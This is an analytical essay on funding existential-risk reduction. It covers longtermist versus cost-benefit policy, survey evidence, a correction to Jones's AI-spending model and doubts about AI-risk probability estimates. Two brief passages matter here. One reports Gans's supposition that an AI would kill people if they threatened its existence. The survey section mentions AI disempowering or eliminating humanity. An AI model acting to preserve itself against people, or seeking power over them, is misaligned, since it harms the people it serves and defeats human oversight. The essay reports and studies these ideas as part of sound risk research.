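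One reason Shulman and Thornley give is that the two policies currently have similar priorities. AI safety research and pandemic prevention rank highly for longtermists and are also cheap ways to save people alive now. Nuclear war is an exception. For this century, Ord estimates a 5% chance of nuclear war but only a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe from it, so a longtermist with a fixed budget would probably move some money from nuclear risk to AI and pandemics. Shulman and Thornley expect this to make little difference, because the best work on AI and pandemics would already have funding.

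Their other reason is that extra spending brings steeply diminishing returns. The most effective measures pass the cost-benefit test, which leaves longtermists only less effective ones to add. Each measure also reduces the benefit of the others, as Shulman and Thornley illustrate with made-up numbers for engineered pathogens. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that such a pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that an outbreak of that size leads to an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer biomedical research would halve the first probability, and monitoring wastewater for new pathogens would halve the second. Either measure alone lowers the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. Once one is in place, the other lowers it by only another 0.25 points.

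The arithmetic is right for measures that work independently on different steps towards a catastrophe, but some measures make each other more effective. A method for making AI systems safe does little good if developers don't use it, and a law that requires safe systems does little good if nobody knows how to build them. Together they could achieve much more than the sum of their separate effects. If a government guided by cost-benefit analysis funded research into the method but rejected the law as too expensive, it could lose most of the benefit of both.

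The best evidence for Shulman and Thornley's claim is how little governments spend now. The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, and spending on AI safety was far smaller. At such low levels, the first extra dollars probably do a lot of good. But we can't infer from this how much risk would remain when a cost-benefit government stopped spending. Shulman and Thornley don't estimate the total effect of either policy, and they say their graph of the shared priorities is not to scale.

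A government that counts 10^14 future lives instead of 330 million Americans will fund even measures about 300,000 times less effective per dollar. If Shulman and Thornley are right, the measures that only a longtermist would fund must together add little to safety. This is plausible for research, where the best projects get money first. It is less plausible for slowing down AI, which could do present people a lot of harm and also prevent much of the danger. If a very long delay would remove most of the risk but harm present people more than it helped them, cost-benefit policy and longtermist policy would lead to very different levels of safety.

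Ord also thinks the gap is wider than Shulman and Thornley suggest, because he expects a smaller package than theirs to pass the cost-benefit test. They reply that countries could narrow the gap by sharing costs. Some climate policies would then pass too, and these reduce existential risk indirectly by making conflict less likely.

### Altruistic willingness to pay

Sharing costs between countries would do little to justify refuges, which save too few present people in any country. Shulman and Thornley propose to fund them through citizens' *altruistic willingness to pay*, the amount people would give to uphold moral commitments that don't directly benefit them. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein argued in 2017 that governments should include this willingness to pay in cost-benefit analysis. They say that people care about wilderness, animals, foreigners and future generations,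 and are worse off when a policy violates those commitments.

US agencies and courts have already done this in a few cases, which Shulman and Thornley list:

- In 2010 the Department of Justice justified rules on access to buildings partly by what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to help those who do. It noted that even a few pennies each would be enough.
- In 2012 the department estimated what Americans would pay to prevent rape, and found that this justified a rule to reduce rape in prisons.
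- In *Ohio v. Department of the Interior* (1989), a federal appeals court struck down a way of measuring damage to nature because it left out *existence value*, the value people get from knowing that a pristine wilderness exists even if they never expect to visit it.

Posner and Sunstein infer from the Ohio case that a court might invalidate a regulation as "arbitrary or capricious" if the agency ignored such values. But the people who need ramps and the prisoners are not future people, and the Ohio case concerned compensation for damage, not whether a new project was worth its cost. An agency that counted concern for people who may never exist would extend these precedents considerably.

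One objection to counting altruism is that people who care about others also care about the costs others bear. If a rule benefits and taxes the same strangers, an analyst who counts concern for their benefits should also count concern for their taxes, and the two cancel. Shulman and Thornley reply that this doesn't apply to refuges, because future generations won't pay for them. Another objection is that altruistic people can give to charity instead. But some would contribute only if they knew others were contributing too, and a government can guarantee that by taxing everyone.

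If 330 million Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for pure longtermist goods, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them. The $5 is an assumption, not a survey result. Shulman and Thornley say that budget is enough for extensive refuges, though they don't give a cost for one. Over a decade it comes to $16.5 billion, more than they propose for AI safety and governance. They also think a strong longtermist government's extra spending on refuges would add little safety, again because of diminishing returns.

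Under this approach, the budget never exceeds what citizens are willing to give, and the government doesn't have to decide whether longtermism is true. Someone with a person-affecting view can accept it, since it counts only the preferences of people alive now. However, it funds refuges only if enough of those people care about the distant future.

Shulman and Thornley therefore want longtermists to persuade the public, and in politics to support only policies that pass a cost-benefit test that counts altruistic willingness to pay. They want longtermists to follow this rule in private as well as in public, even after governments have funded every policy that passes. They fear that otherwise people will suspect longtermists of wanting to use the state to burden the present generation and will shut them out of politics.

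### Ord's objection

In response to Shulman and Thornley's draft, Ord denied that concern for future generations has to lead to excessive demands on citizens. He said many people think all human beings matter equally regardless of race or birthplace, yet don't conclude that a government may demand vast sacrifices from its citizens to help foreigners. Similarly, someone can believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still think there are limits to the sacrifices a government may impose. Uncertainty about ethics, or respect for people who disagree, could also moderate what a longtermist asks for.

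His own budget proposal is moderate. He estimates that the world spends less than 0.001% of its income on existential risks. He would increase this at least a hundredfold, and suggests 1% as a possible longer-term target. By his reckoning, Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion is 2% of one year's US GDP, or 0.2% a year over the decade. His longer-term target is five times that share of income, but still far smaller than the sacrifices they warn about.

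Thornley agreed that some longtermist arguments don't overshoot, and said the objection was meant for the best-known one, the astronomical-value argument. He complained that a government can't use the others to decide where to stop. A finance ministry has to know how much a measure must reduce the risk per $1 billion to be worth funding, and it can't work that out from a general belief that extinction is especially bad.

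Ord's point shows that longtermists can have limits. Thornley is right that a government needs to know how much to spend, but his own proposal doesn't yet give a figure for refuges, because that depends on altruistic willingness to pay, which nobody has measured.

They also disagreed about the phrase "democratically unacceptable". Ord thought "infeasible" would be more accurate, because elected leaders may act on moral grounds before the public is ready, as some did in ending slavery. Thornley answered that imposing heavy burdens far beyond what citizens are willing to bear would also be wrong. He did not object to small policies that fail a cost-benefit test, so in practice they disagree mainly about expensive ones.

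### Reasons to value survival without counting lives

Several philosophers offer reasons to care about human survival that don't depend on how many people could live in the future. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live out a normal life but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He thinks many activities, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would then seem much less worthwhile. If so, people alive now depend on others living after them. This argument relies on a premise about what makes present lives meaningful, and it doesn't assume that extra lives make the world better. It is stronger for an extinction that people see coming than for a sudden one, which would give nobody time to become discouraged. In the sudden case, the argument depends on the claim that unfinished projects lose some of their value even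 if nobody finds out.

Johann Frick's *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake. People can think it important to preserve a language or an animal species without thinking that the world needs as many speakers or animals as possible. Similarly, Frick thinks there can be a strong reason to keep humanity going and no reason to make it larger. This assumes that humanity as a whole has value beyond that of the people in it, which someone who cares only about individuals will reject.

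Ord appeals to the past as well as the future. Humanity has lasted about 10,000 generations, and he thinks people may have a special reason not to be the generation that ends it. The premise is that people owe something to their predecessors, or to a project they inherited.

Another possibility is that future people have moral claims on us, but that these are weaker than those of people alive now. Critics of the idea that failing to create people can be wrong often assume that any claims possible people had would have to be equivalent to an existing person's claim to be benefited. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) argue in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that Parfit's work shows this assumption to be false.

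Except for Scheffler's, these arguments all give a direct reason to build refuges, because a few thousand survivors could keep humanity going. The strength of that reason depends on how much humanity's survival is worth compared with saving lives, which none of the arguments settles. The table shows the most a government would pay for each of two refuges if it valued humanity's survival as highly as the lives of 330 million people, in addition to any lives saved. One is the refuge in the earlier example, and the other is a much less effective refuge that lowers the risk of extinction by only one in a million. All values are undiscounted and count each life at $7 million.

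| What the government counts | Refuge that lowers the risk by 1 in 1,000 | Refuge that lowers it by 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| The 10,000 occupants | $70 million | $70,000 |
| Humanity's survival, valued at 330 million lives | $2.3 trillion | $2.3 billion |
| 10^14 future lives | $700 quadrillion | $700 trillion |

On the middle view, the government would pay over 30,000 times as much for a refuge as it would for the occupants' sake alone. But it wouldn't bankrupt the country to reduce extinction risk by one in a million, which supports Ord's claim that valuing survival doesn't have to justify excessive spending.

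### What the public thinks

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether ordinary people share Parfit's view that extinction is far worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone. They asked 1,251 British participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. They then asked those participants whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. They counted people who chose the second as finding extinction *uniquely bad*.

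The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of the question. One version gave no further information. In the second, the researchers asked people to remember the long-term consequences and pointed out that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future. In the third, they told people that humanity would live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression, unless it died out. In the other two, they replaced the people with zebras or replaced death with sterilization, to see whether participants would focus less on the victims. They repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans.

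| Version | Found extinction uniquely bad, UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% |

The American results follow the same pattern with lower percentages, although the effect of sterilization was not statistically significant. Among University of Oxford students, 37% found extinction uniquely bad when given no further information, and 77% did when the scenario included the utopian future. Schubert and colleagues also surveyed people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, and 86% of them found extinction uniquely bad without further information.

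Shulman and Thornley cite the British figures of 23%, 50% and 77% as a reason to think longtermists could persuade the public. The experiment suggests that many people overlook the long-term future until someone mentions it. But the percentages come from different groups of people, so the study didn't show anyone changing their mind. The percentages also leave out people who ranked the outcomes differently, and including those people lowers the figures to 19%, 39% and 67%. The highest figure also depends on a promise of utopia. In a separate American survey by the researchers who ran the experiment, people on average expected the future to be about as good as the present.

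The question also sets a high bar for counting someone as finding extinction uniquely bad. If someone judges a catastrophe by its deaths plus a separate loss for the end of humanity, going from 80% dead to 100% is worse than going from no deaths to 80% only if that loss outweighs the deaths of 60% of the world's population, or nearly 5 billion people. Someone who values humanity's survival as highly as a billion lives, which is more than the table above assumes, would still be counted as not finding extinction uniquely bad. So the low figure in the unprompted group doesn't mean that few people would pay for refuges.

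Later surveys asked about priorities instead. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues report that 66% to 70% of people across two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction in the next 100 years would be bad. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. The first two are close to the philosophers' reasons for valuing survival.

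How much priority people give to preventing extinction depends on how they are asked. When Coleman and colleagues asked about it in isolation, 63% of Americans agreed that it should be society's highest priority, and the median respondent said the world should spend 11% of its income on it. When Americans in another survey ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes. A survey that asked only about refuges might therefore greatly overstate what people would give up for them.

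Coleman and colleagues also tried to change people's priorities. In one experiment with 1,000 Americans, they first asked half the participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. This lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it didn't change how participants ranked extinction against other issues. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value didn't change participants' priorities either. The experiments covered scale and probability, not the importance of future generations, so they don't refute Shulman and Thornley's hope that longtermists can raise altruistic willingness to pay. But they suggest that persuading people extinction would be terrible may not be enough to make them pay more to prevent it.

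## Jones's estimate of how much of GDP to spend on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates how much to spend on reducing the risk from AI, whereas Shulman and Thornley asked whether a fixed package of measures was worth its cost. Jones concludes that under most of the assumptions he tries, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even if we give no weight to future generations. In the United States, 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, about 300 times what Shulman and Thornley propose for AI.

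Jones starts from the value of a statistical life, which US agencies put at around $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones explains that income is an annual amount, whereas the $100,000 protects all of a person's remaining life, perhaps 40 years or more. If the danger will arrive once in the next 10 to 20 years, he thinks spending 5% to 10% of income each year could be appropriate. But $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, and money may not be able to do that.

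Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile. Jones says the analogy has many limits, including that the pandemic was fairly short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. An earlier model he built with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow implied that society would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic expected to kill 0.44% of people.

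The comparison also leaves out what the sacrifice achieved. Four percent of GDP is about $3,400 per person. At $10 million per life, that is worth paying if it lowers each person's risk of death by at least 0.034 percentage points, about a ninth of 0.3%. Staying at home plausibly did that much during a pandemic, but nobody knows of an equally dependable way to make AI safer.

### The model

In Jones's model, society divides its income between consumption and safety for a period of ten years. At the end of the period, AI either kills everyone or doesn't, and the survivors enjoy the rest of their lives. More spending on safety means less consumption now and a better chance of surviving. The best budget is the one at which giving up another dollar of consumption would buy exactly a dollar's worth of safety. If *s* is the share of GDP spent on safety, this happens when

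s/(1−s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The risk is the probability of extinction at that level of spending. The value of life is the worth of an average American's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Consumption per person is about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth around 180 years of consumption.

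Jones suggests an effectiveness of at least 0.01 and a risk of 1%, which gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP. His July 2025 slides use an effectiveness of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1%, which gives the same answer. In both versions he puts question marks beside the effectiveness and the risk.

For a fuller calculation he needs to say how the risk responds to money. He assumes that

risk = (1−φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx),

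where δ₀ is the baseline risk, φ is the fraction of it that money could ever remove, x is spending and α measures how well the spending works. The first part of the formula is the risk that would remain however much society spent. The second part shrinks as spending rises, but each extra dollar achieves a little less than the one before.

In Jones's main case, the baseline risk is 1%, and half of it is removable. Spending one year's entire GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75%, as Jones told an audience in August 2025. The average American in the model is 40 years old with 40 years left to live. The danger arrives ten years later, when 30 of those years remain, so Jones lowers the value of the life to $7.5 million. After a small discount for the delay, the life is worth about 120 years of consumption.

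On these assumptions, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. If the baseline risk is 0.5% instead of 1%, the best budget falls to 8.3% of GDP, and if it is 2%, the best budget rises to 23.2%.

Many of the inputs are guesses, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values. The baseline risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, the fraction of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate from 0% to 99%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the length of the period from 5 to 20 years. He repeated the simulations with some concern for future people, and again with baseline risks of up to 10%.

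| | Present people only | One future generation counted | Present people only, risk up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best budget, share of GDP a year | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Simulations with no spending | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Simulations with at least 1% of GDP | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

These figures haven't changed since Jones's draft of January 2025, but he has become more cautious about their implications. In that draft, he concluded that even a selfish perspective implies "we should be spending significant amounts". In the March version, he wrote that we might. Jones repeats in the published chapter's abstract that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most cases. When Gilson (2026) interviewed him for Stanford's business school, he still gave an average slightly above 8%, with no spending in about a third of simulations.

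### A mismatch of units

Jones's main result can't be right as it stands, because the spending he recommends is nearly four times what the risk reduction is worth. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP. Jones values eliminating all the removable risk at only 0.6 of a year's GDP (half of 1% multiplied by 120). His recommended budget removes two-thirds of that risk, a benefit worth about 0.4 of a year's GDP.

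The problem is that Jones counts ten years of spending when he works out how much safety it buys, but only one year of spending when he works out the cost. His test for when to spend nothing makes this easy to see. He says society should spend nothing if

ξ × T × WTP < 1,

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years of spending, and WTP is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the main case this comes to 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so Jones concludes that a large budget is worthwhile. But spending for ten years also costs ten times as much as spending for one, so T should drop out of the test. What remains is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Society would give up a year's GDP and receive safety worth less than a third of that.

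The same result holds in dollars. Lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75% is worth about $17,000 to each person but costs each person a year's consumption, or $56,000. The model treats consumption and GDP as equal. With actual GDP of $85,000 per person, the cost would exceed the benefit by even more.

Because returns diminish, the first dollars buy somewhat more safety than the average dollar, but each still buys only about 42 cents' worth. With consistent units, the best budget in Jones's main case is therefore zero. The March version and both sets of slides use the same formulas as the January draft, and the numbers Jones gave in 2026 result from the mismatched units.

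The next table recalculates each of his cases. Spending is worthwhile only if the first dollar buys more than a dollar's worth of safety.

| Case | Jones's best budget, share of GDP a year | Value of safety from the first dollar, consistent units |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | $0.42 |
| Baseline risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | $0.21 |
| Baseline risk of 2% | 23.2% | $0.85 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | $0.17 |
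| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | $0.68 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | $0.14 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | $0.98 |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% | $0.21 |
| Life valued at $15 million | 20.2% | $0.63 |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | $0.52 |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | $0.26 |
| One future generation counted | 29.5% | $1.55 |

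In every case that counts only present people, the best budget is now zero, although in one of them the first dollar buys 98 cents' worth of safety. Changing two assumptions in favour of spending can make it worthwhile. With a baseline risk of 2% and lives valued at $15 million, the first dollar buys $1.27 worth of safety, and the best budget is about 2.7% of GDP a year.

An approximate recalculation of the simulations with Jones's original ranges also lowers the share of cases that support some spending, from 67% to about 15%. If the baseline risk can be as high as 10%, the share is about half. His claim that at least 1% of GDP is justified in most cases therefore doesn't hold for present people on the ranges he chose.

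### What the corrected model supports

The corrected model still justifies very large budgets when the risk is high enough. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the baseline risk for the decade exceeds about 2.4%. At a 5% risk, which is within the range of median answers in the survey of AI researchers that he cites, the best budget is 8.3% of GDP a year. At 10%, it is 15.8%, the figure he originally gave for a 1% risk, because correcting the units for a ten-year period means it takes ten times the risk to justify the same budget.

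The result also depends heavily on how much spending reduces the risk, and Jones's main assumption about this is very pessimistic for small budgets. If spending a year's US GDP, about $31 trillion, eliminates half of the removable risk, then the first $1 billion eliminates only about 0.001% of the total risk. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would eliminate at least 1% of it, about 900 times as much.

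Suppose they are right about the first $1 billion and Jones is right that the baseline risk is 1%. The money would then lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 10,000 and save 34,000 American lives in expectation, worth about $230 billion on Jones's valuation. Someone who counts only present people should spend it, but under Jones's own assumption about effectiveness, the same person, with the same ethics and estimate of the risk, should spend none of it.

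Both assumptions could be roughly right at different scales. The best research projects might be very cheap for what they achieve, while the thousandth billion dollars achieves almost nothing. Jones's main formula can't represent this, because its returns diminish so slowly that the first $1 billion works hardly any better than the hundredth. His simpler three-factor formula can, because a constant effectiveness of 0.01 makes the earliest dollars extremely productive. With consistent units, that formula gives 0.18% of GDP a year, or about $56 billion for the United States, instead of 1.8%. This is still far more than anyone spends on AI safety, but it depends on an effectiveness figure that Jones only calls plausible. At the end of his July slides, he asks, among other questions, what evidence there is that spending reduces the risk.

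In August, Jones ended with a smaller proposal, saying it was straightforward to justify spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP. If we count only Americans alive now, that sum is worth spending if it lowers the probability of extinction by about 1 in 23,000. That reduction isn't an outlandish hope for such a budget, but it is about four times what his main assumptions imply, so the proposal needs an argument about what the money would buy.

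The corrected model also changes what Jones's work shows about longtermism. He presents future generations as an optional addition that raises an already large budget. He adds a single future generation the size of the present population and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. With consistent units and a risk of 1%, this raises the best budget from nothing to about 5% of GDP a year. (Jones describes the addition as tripling the value at stake, which would give about 3%, but reproducing his 29.5% takes a slightly larger factor.) At some levels of risk, then, concern for future people decides whether to spend anything. That concern can be modest, since it only has to cover 8 billion extra lives rather than 10^14. If the risk is 5%, or if the first dollars are much more effective than Jones assumes, concern for present people is enough to justify spending.

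None of this involves fanaticism. Jones's original budget would lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 300. On his pessimistic assumptions, even $100 billion a year for ten years would lower it by about 1 in 9,000, which is above all but the strictest thresholds for ignoring small probabilities.

### Responses from economists

In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh accepts Jones's results. He says that it takes no heroic ethical assumptions to conclude that extinction risk deserves serious attention, and he cites the figures of 1% and 8% of GDP as support. His conclusion may well be true, but those figures depend on the mismatched units.

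In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, Judith Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest significantly more in reducing AI risk. But she questions whether the usual value of a life is the right measure. Using it for extinction assumes that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths, and she suggests checking this against what governments pay to prevent another kind of extinction.

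Her example is asteroids. She estimates that without defences, there would be a 2.4 in a million chance each year of an asteroid devastating the United States. NASA's work on finding and deflecting asteroids has perhaps halved that risk, at a total cost she generously puts at $3 billion. Over ten years this lowers the probability by 12 in a million, which works out to about 4,000 lives saved among 340 million Americans. The government has therefore paid around $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's calculation. If Jones used her figure, his main case would call for no spending even with his original units.

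Chevalier's estimate is probably too low. About two-fifths of the risk she counts comes from smaller asteroids that could destroy a city, and she treats a strike by one of these anywhere in the United States as killing the whole population. Without these asteroids, her estimate rises to about $1.2 million per life, still less than a sixth of Jones's.

The meaning of the low figure is less clear. She suggests that people may consider extinction less bad than the sum of the deaths, which is the opposite of Parfit's view, or that they may care a great deal but have trouble judging small probabilities. She cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 60% of American adults wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA and only 9% opposed it. That fits the second explanation better. A space agency's budget is much weaker evidence of what citizens want than the amounts people pay to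 reduce their own risks, because people making those payments can see what they are giving up.

Chevalier's other objection is that Covid and road safety differ from AI in who benefits. People who stayed at home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. A country that prevents extinction protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing. Chevalier finds that Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States on protection against asteroids, roughly in line with the lower value it places on a life, while the rest of the world spends almost nothing. She expects AI to be harder still, because if the United States restrained its own AI industry, other countries might see a chance to get ahead and take more risks, undoing some of the benefit.

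In *i think we will be ok*, written after he heard Jones present the paper, Joshua Gans doubts that there is anything useful to spend the money on. He says the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. He argues that AI's value also makes us safer, because an AI system would have a reason to kill people only if they threatened its existence, and they won't threaten something they find so useful. This argument addresses only one of many possible motives, and Gans thinks malicious people armed with AI are a more pressing danger.

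His first point matters more for Jones's calculation. Jones assumes that AI will arrive anyway and that safety costs only the money spent on it. Like Shulman and Thornley's budget, Jones's budget leaves out the growth and medical progress that people would lose if safety required delay. Jones examined that trade-off in a separate 2024 paper.

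## Whether estimates of AI extinction risk are good enough for policy

Shulman and Thornley, like Jones, need a probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, but nobody has measured one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should therefore ignore the figures in circulation. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in 2024 in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Anyone would ask for their evidence. They think people forget to ask when the subject is AI, because a percentage looks calculated even when it is a guess.

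They don't object to forecasting as research or to companies using forecasts in their own decisions, but they hold governments to a higher standard because a liberal democracy has to justify restrictions to people who may reasonably disagree. If officials ban the open release of AI models because of an estimate of extinction risk, they must be able to explain where the estimate came from.

### Where a probability could come from

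Insurers estimate a driver's risk by counting accidents among similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice of which drivers count as similar might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Extinction from AI has no similar past cases to count. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Extrapolating from the few deaths that AI has already caused wouldn't help either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that the trend would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe today's systems rather than the future ones that people fear.

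Scientists can also estimate the probability of an unprecedented event if they understand what would cause it. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relationship between their frequency and energy to estimate how often larger impacts, which nobody has seen, would occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how much energy it would take to darken the skies and ruin harvests around the world.

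Governments act on estimates of asteroid risk even though the risk is tiny. NASA's $3 billion of work on asteroids addresses a danger to the United States that, on Chevalier's figures, was about 1 in 42,000 per decade before that work. Most published estimates of AI risk are far higher. But astronomers can explain how they reached their estimate, and they can improve it by tracking asteroids' orbits to learn whether they are likely to hit.

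Models of AI risk have weaker foundations. Some researchers predict how much computing power human-level AI will need by assuming that it must perform as many computations as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much shakier than the physics of asteroids. The method also doesn't estimate the chance of losing control of AI. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates used a chain of conditional probabilities to estimate the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but stressed that the uncertainty in such inputs spans several orders of magnitude. A model like this still relies on people's guesses, though it makes them easier to inspect.

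Without past cases or a reliable model, forecasters have only their own judgement, which might be enough if some of them had proved good at this kind of question. Superforecasters have proved good at geopolitical questions, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that success at predicting elections tells us little about skill at predicting AI disasters. They add that we can't use a track record to identify a forecaster who overestimates the probability of rare events. They compare a perfect forecaster with one who never gives a probability below 1% but is otherwise identical. They calculate that each would have to make about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule, or about a trillion under another, before we could be 95% sure that the perfect one would score higher.

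These numbers are so large because Narayanan and Kapoor assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, which lets luck hide the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either rule. If all the questions were about events with a probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Exaggeration is therefore detectable in principle, but nobody has 1,000 settled questions about AI disasters, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion still holds for AI.

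Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most of the errors are overestimates. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. One popular scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to err on the high side. Narayanan and Kapoor find the reasons to expect underestimates less persuasive, and they also set those reasons aside because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict others' freedom.

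### What researchers and forecasters estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the 2022 forecasting tournament the best exercise of its kind. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, with money as an incentive, and few changed their minds. A quarter of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. Three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. If a government had to use one group's figures, Narayanan and Kapoor would choose the superforecasters', though they suspect that even those may be vast overestimates.

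The largest surveys on AI extinction risk are of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey by AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

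AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. The median had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the writer Richard Hanania reports that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

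The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed the institute's standing panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. Experts gave separate answers for a world where AI remains a capable assistant and one where it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

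| Who and when | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people by 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
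| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people by 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |

Only the first two rows are about extinction alone. The AI Impacts question, like Ord's estimate, also covers futures in which AI rules over people without killing them. The catastrophe that the 2026 panel considered could leave 7 billion survivors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that civilisation could collapse without everyone dying, since people live in scattered places and some depend little on modern infrastructure. To cause extinction, AI would also need some way to kill the survivors.

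Small changes in wording seem to affect researchers' answers less than the choice of outcome does. In the journal version of the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. The lowest share came from a question about how good or bad advanced AI would be overall, according to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*. Adding a 100-year limit left the typical answer at 5%. Researchers were much less consistent about timing. In the 2024 survey, they expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not expect every occupation to be automatable until 2098.

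Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. Before a Harvard event, researchers asked the audience a version of the AI Impacts question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend and partly to the changed question, which asked about "unimpeded" AI development.

A milder version of the same problem affects the AI Impacts surveys. In December 2024, AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses and got 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. If none of the researchers who didn't reply would have said the same, the true share would be about 5%. That is an extreme assumption, but a commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) thought unworried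 researchers had probably been less likely to open the 2023 survey, which had a response rate of 15%. AI Impacts also thinks people at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

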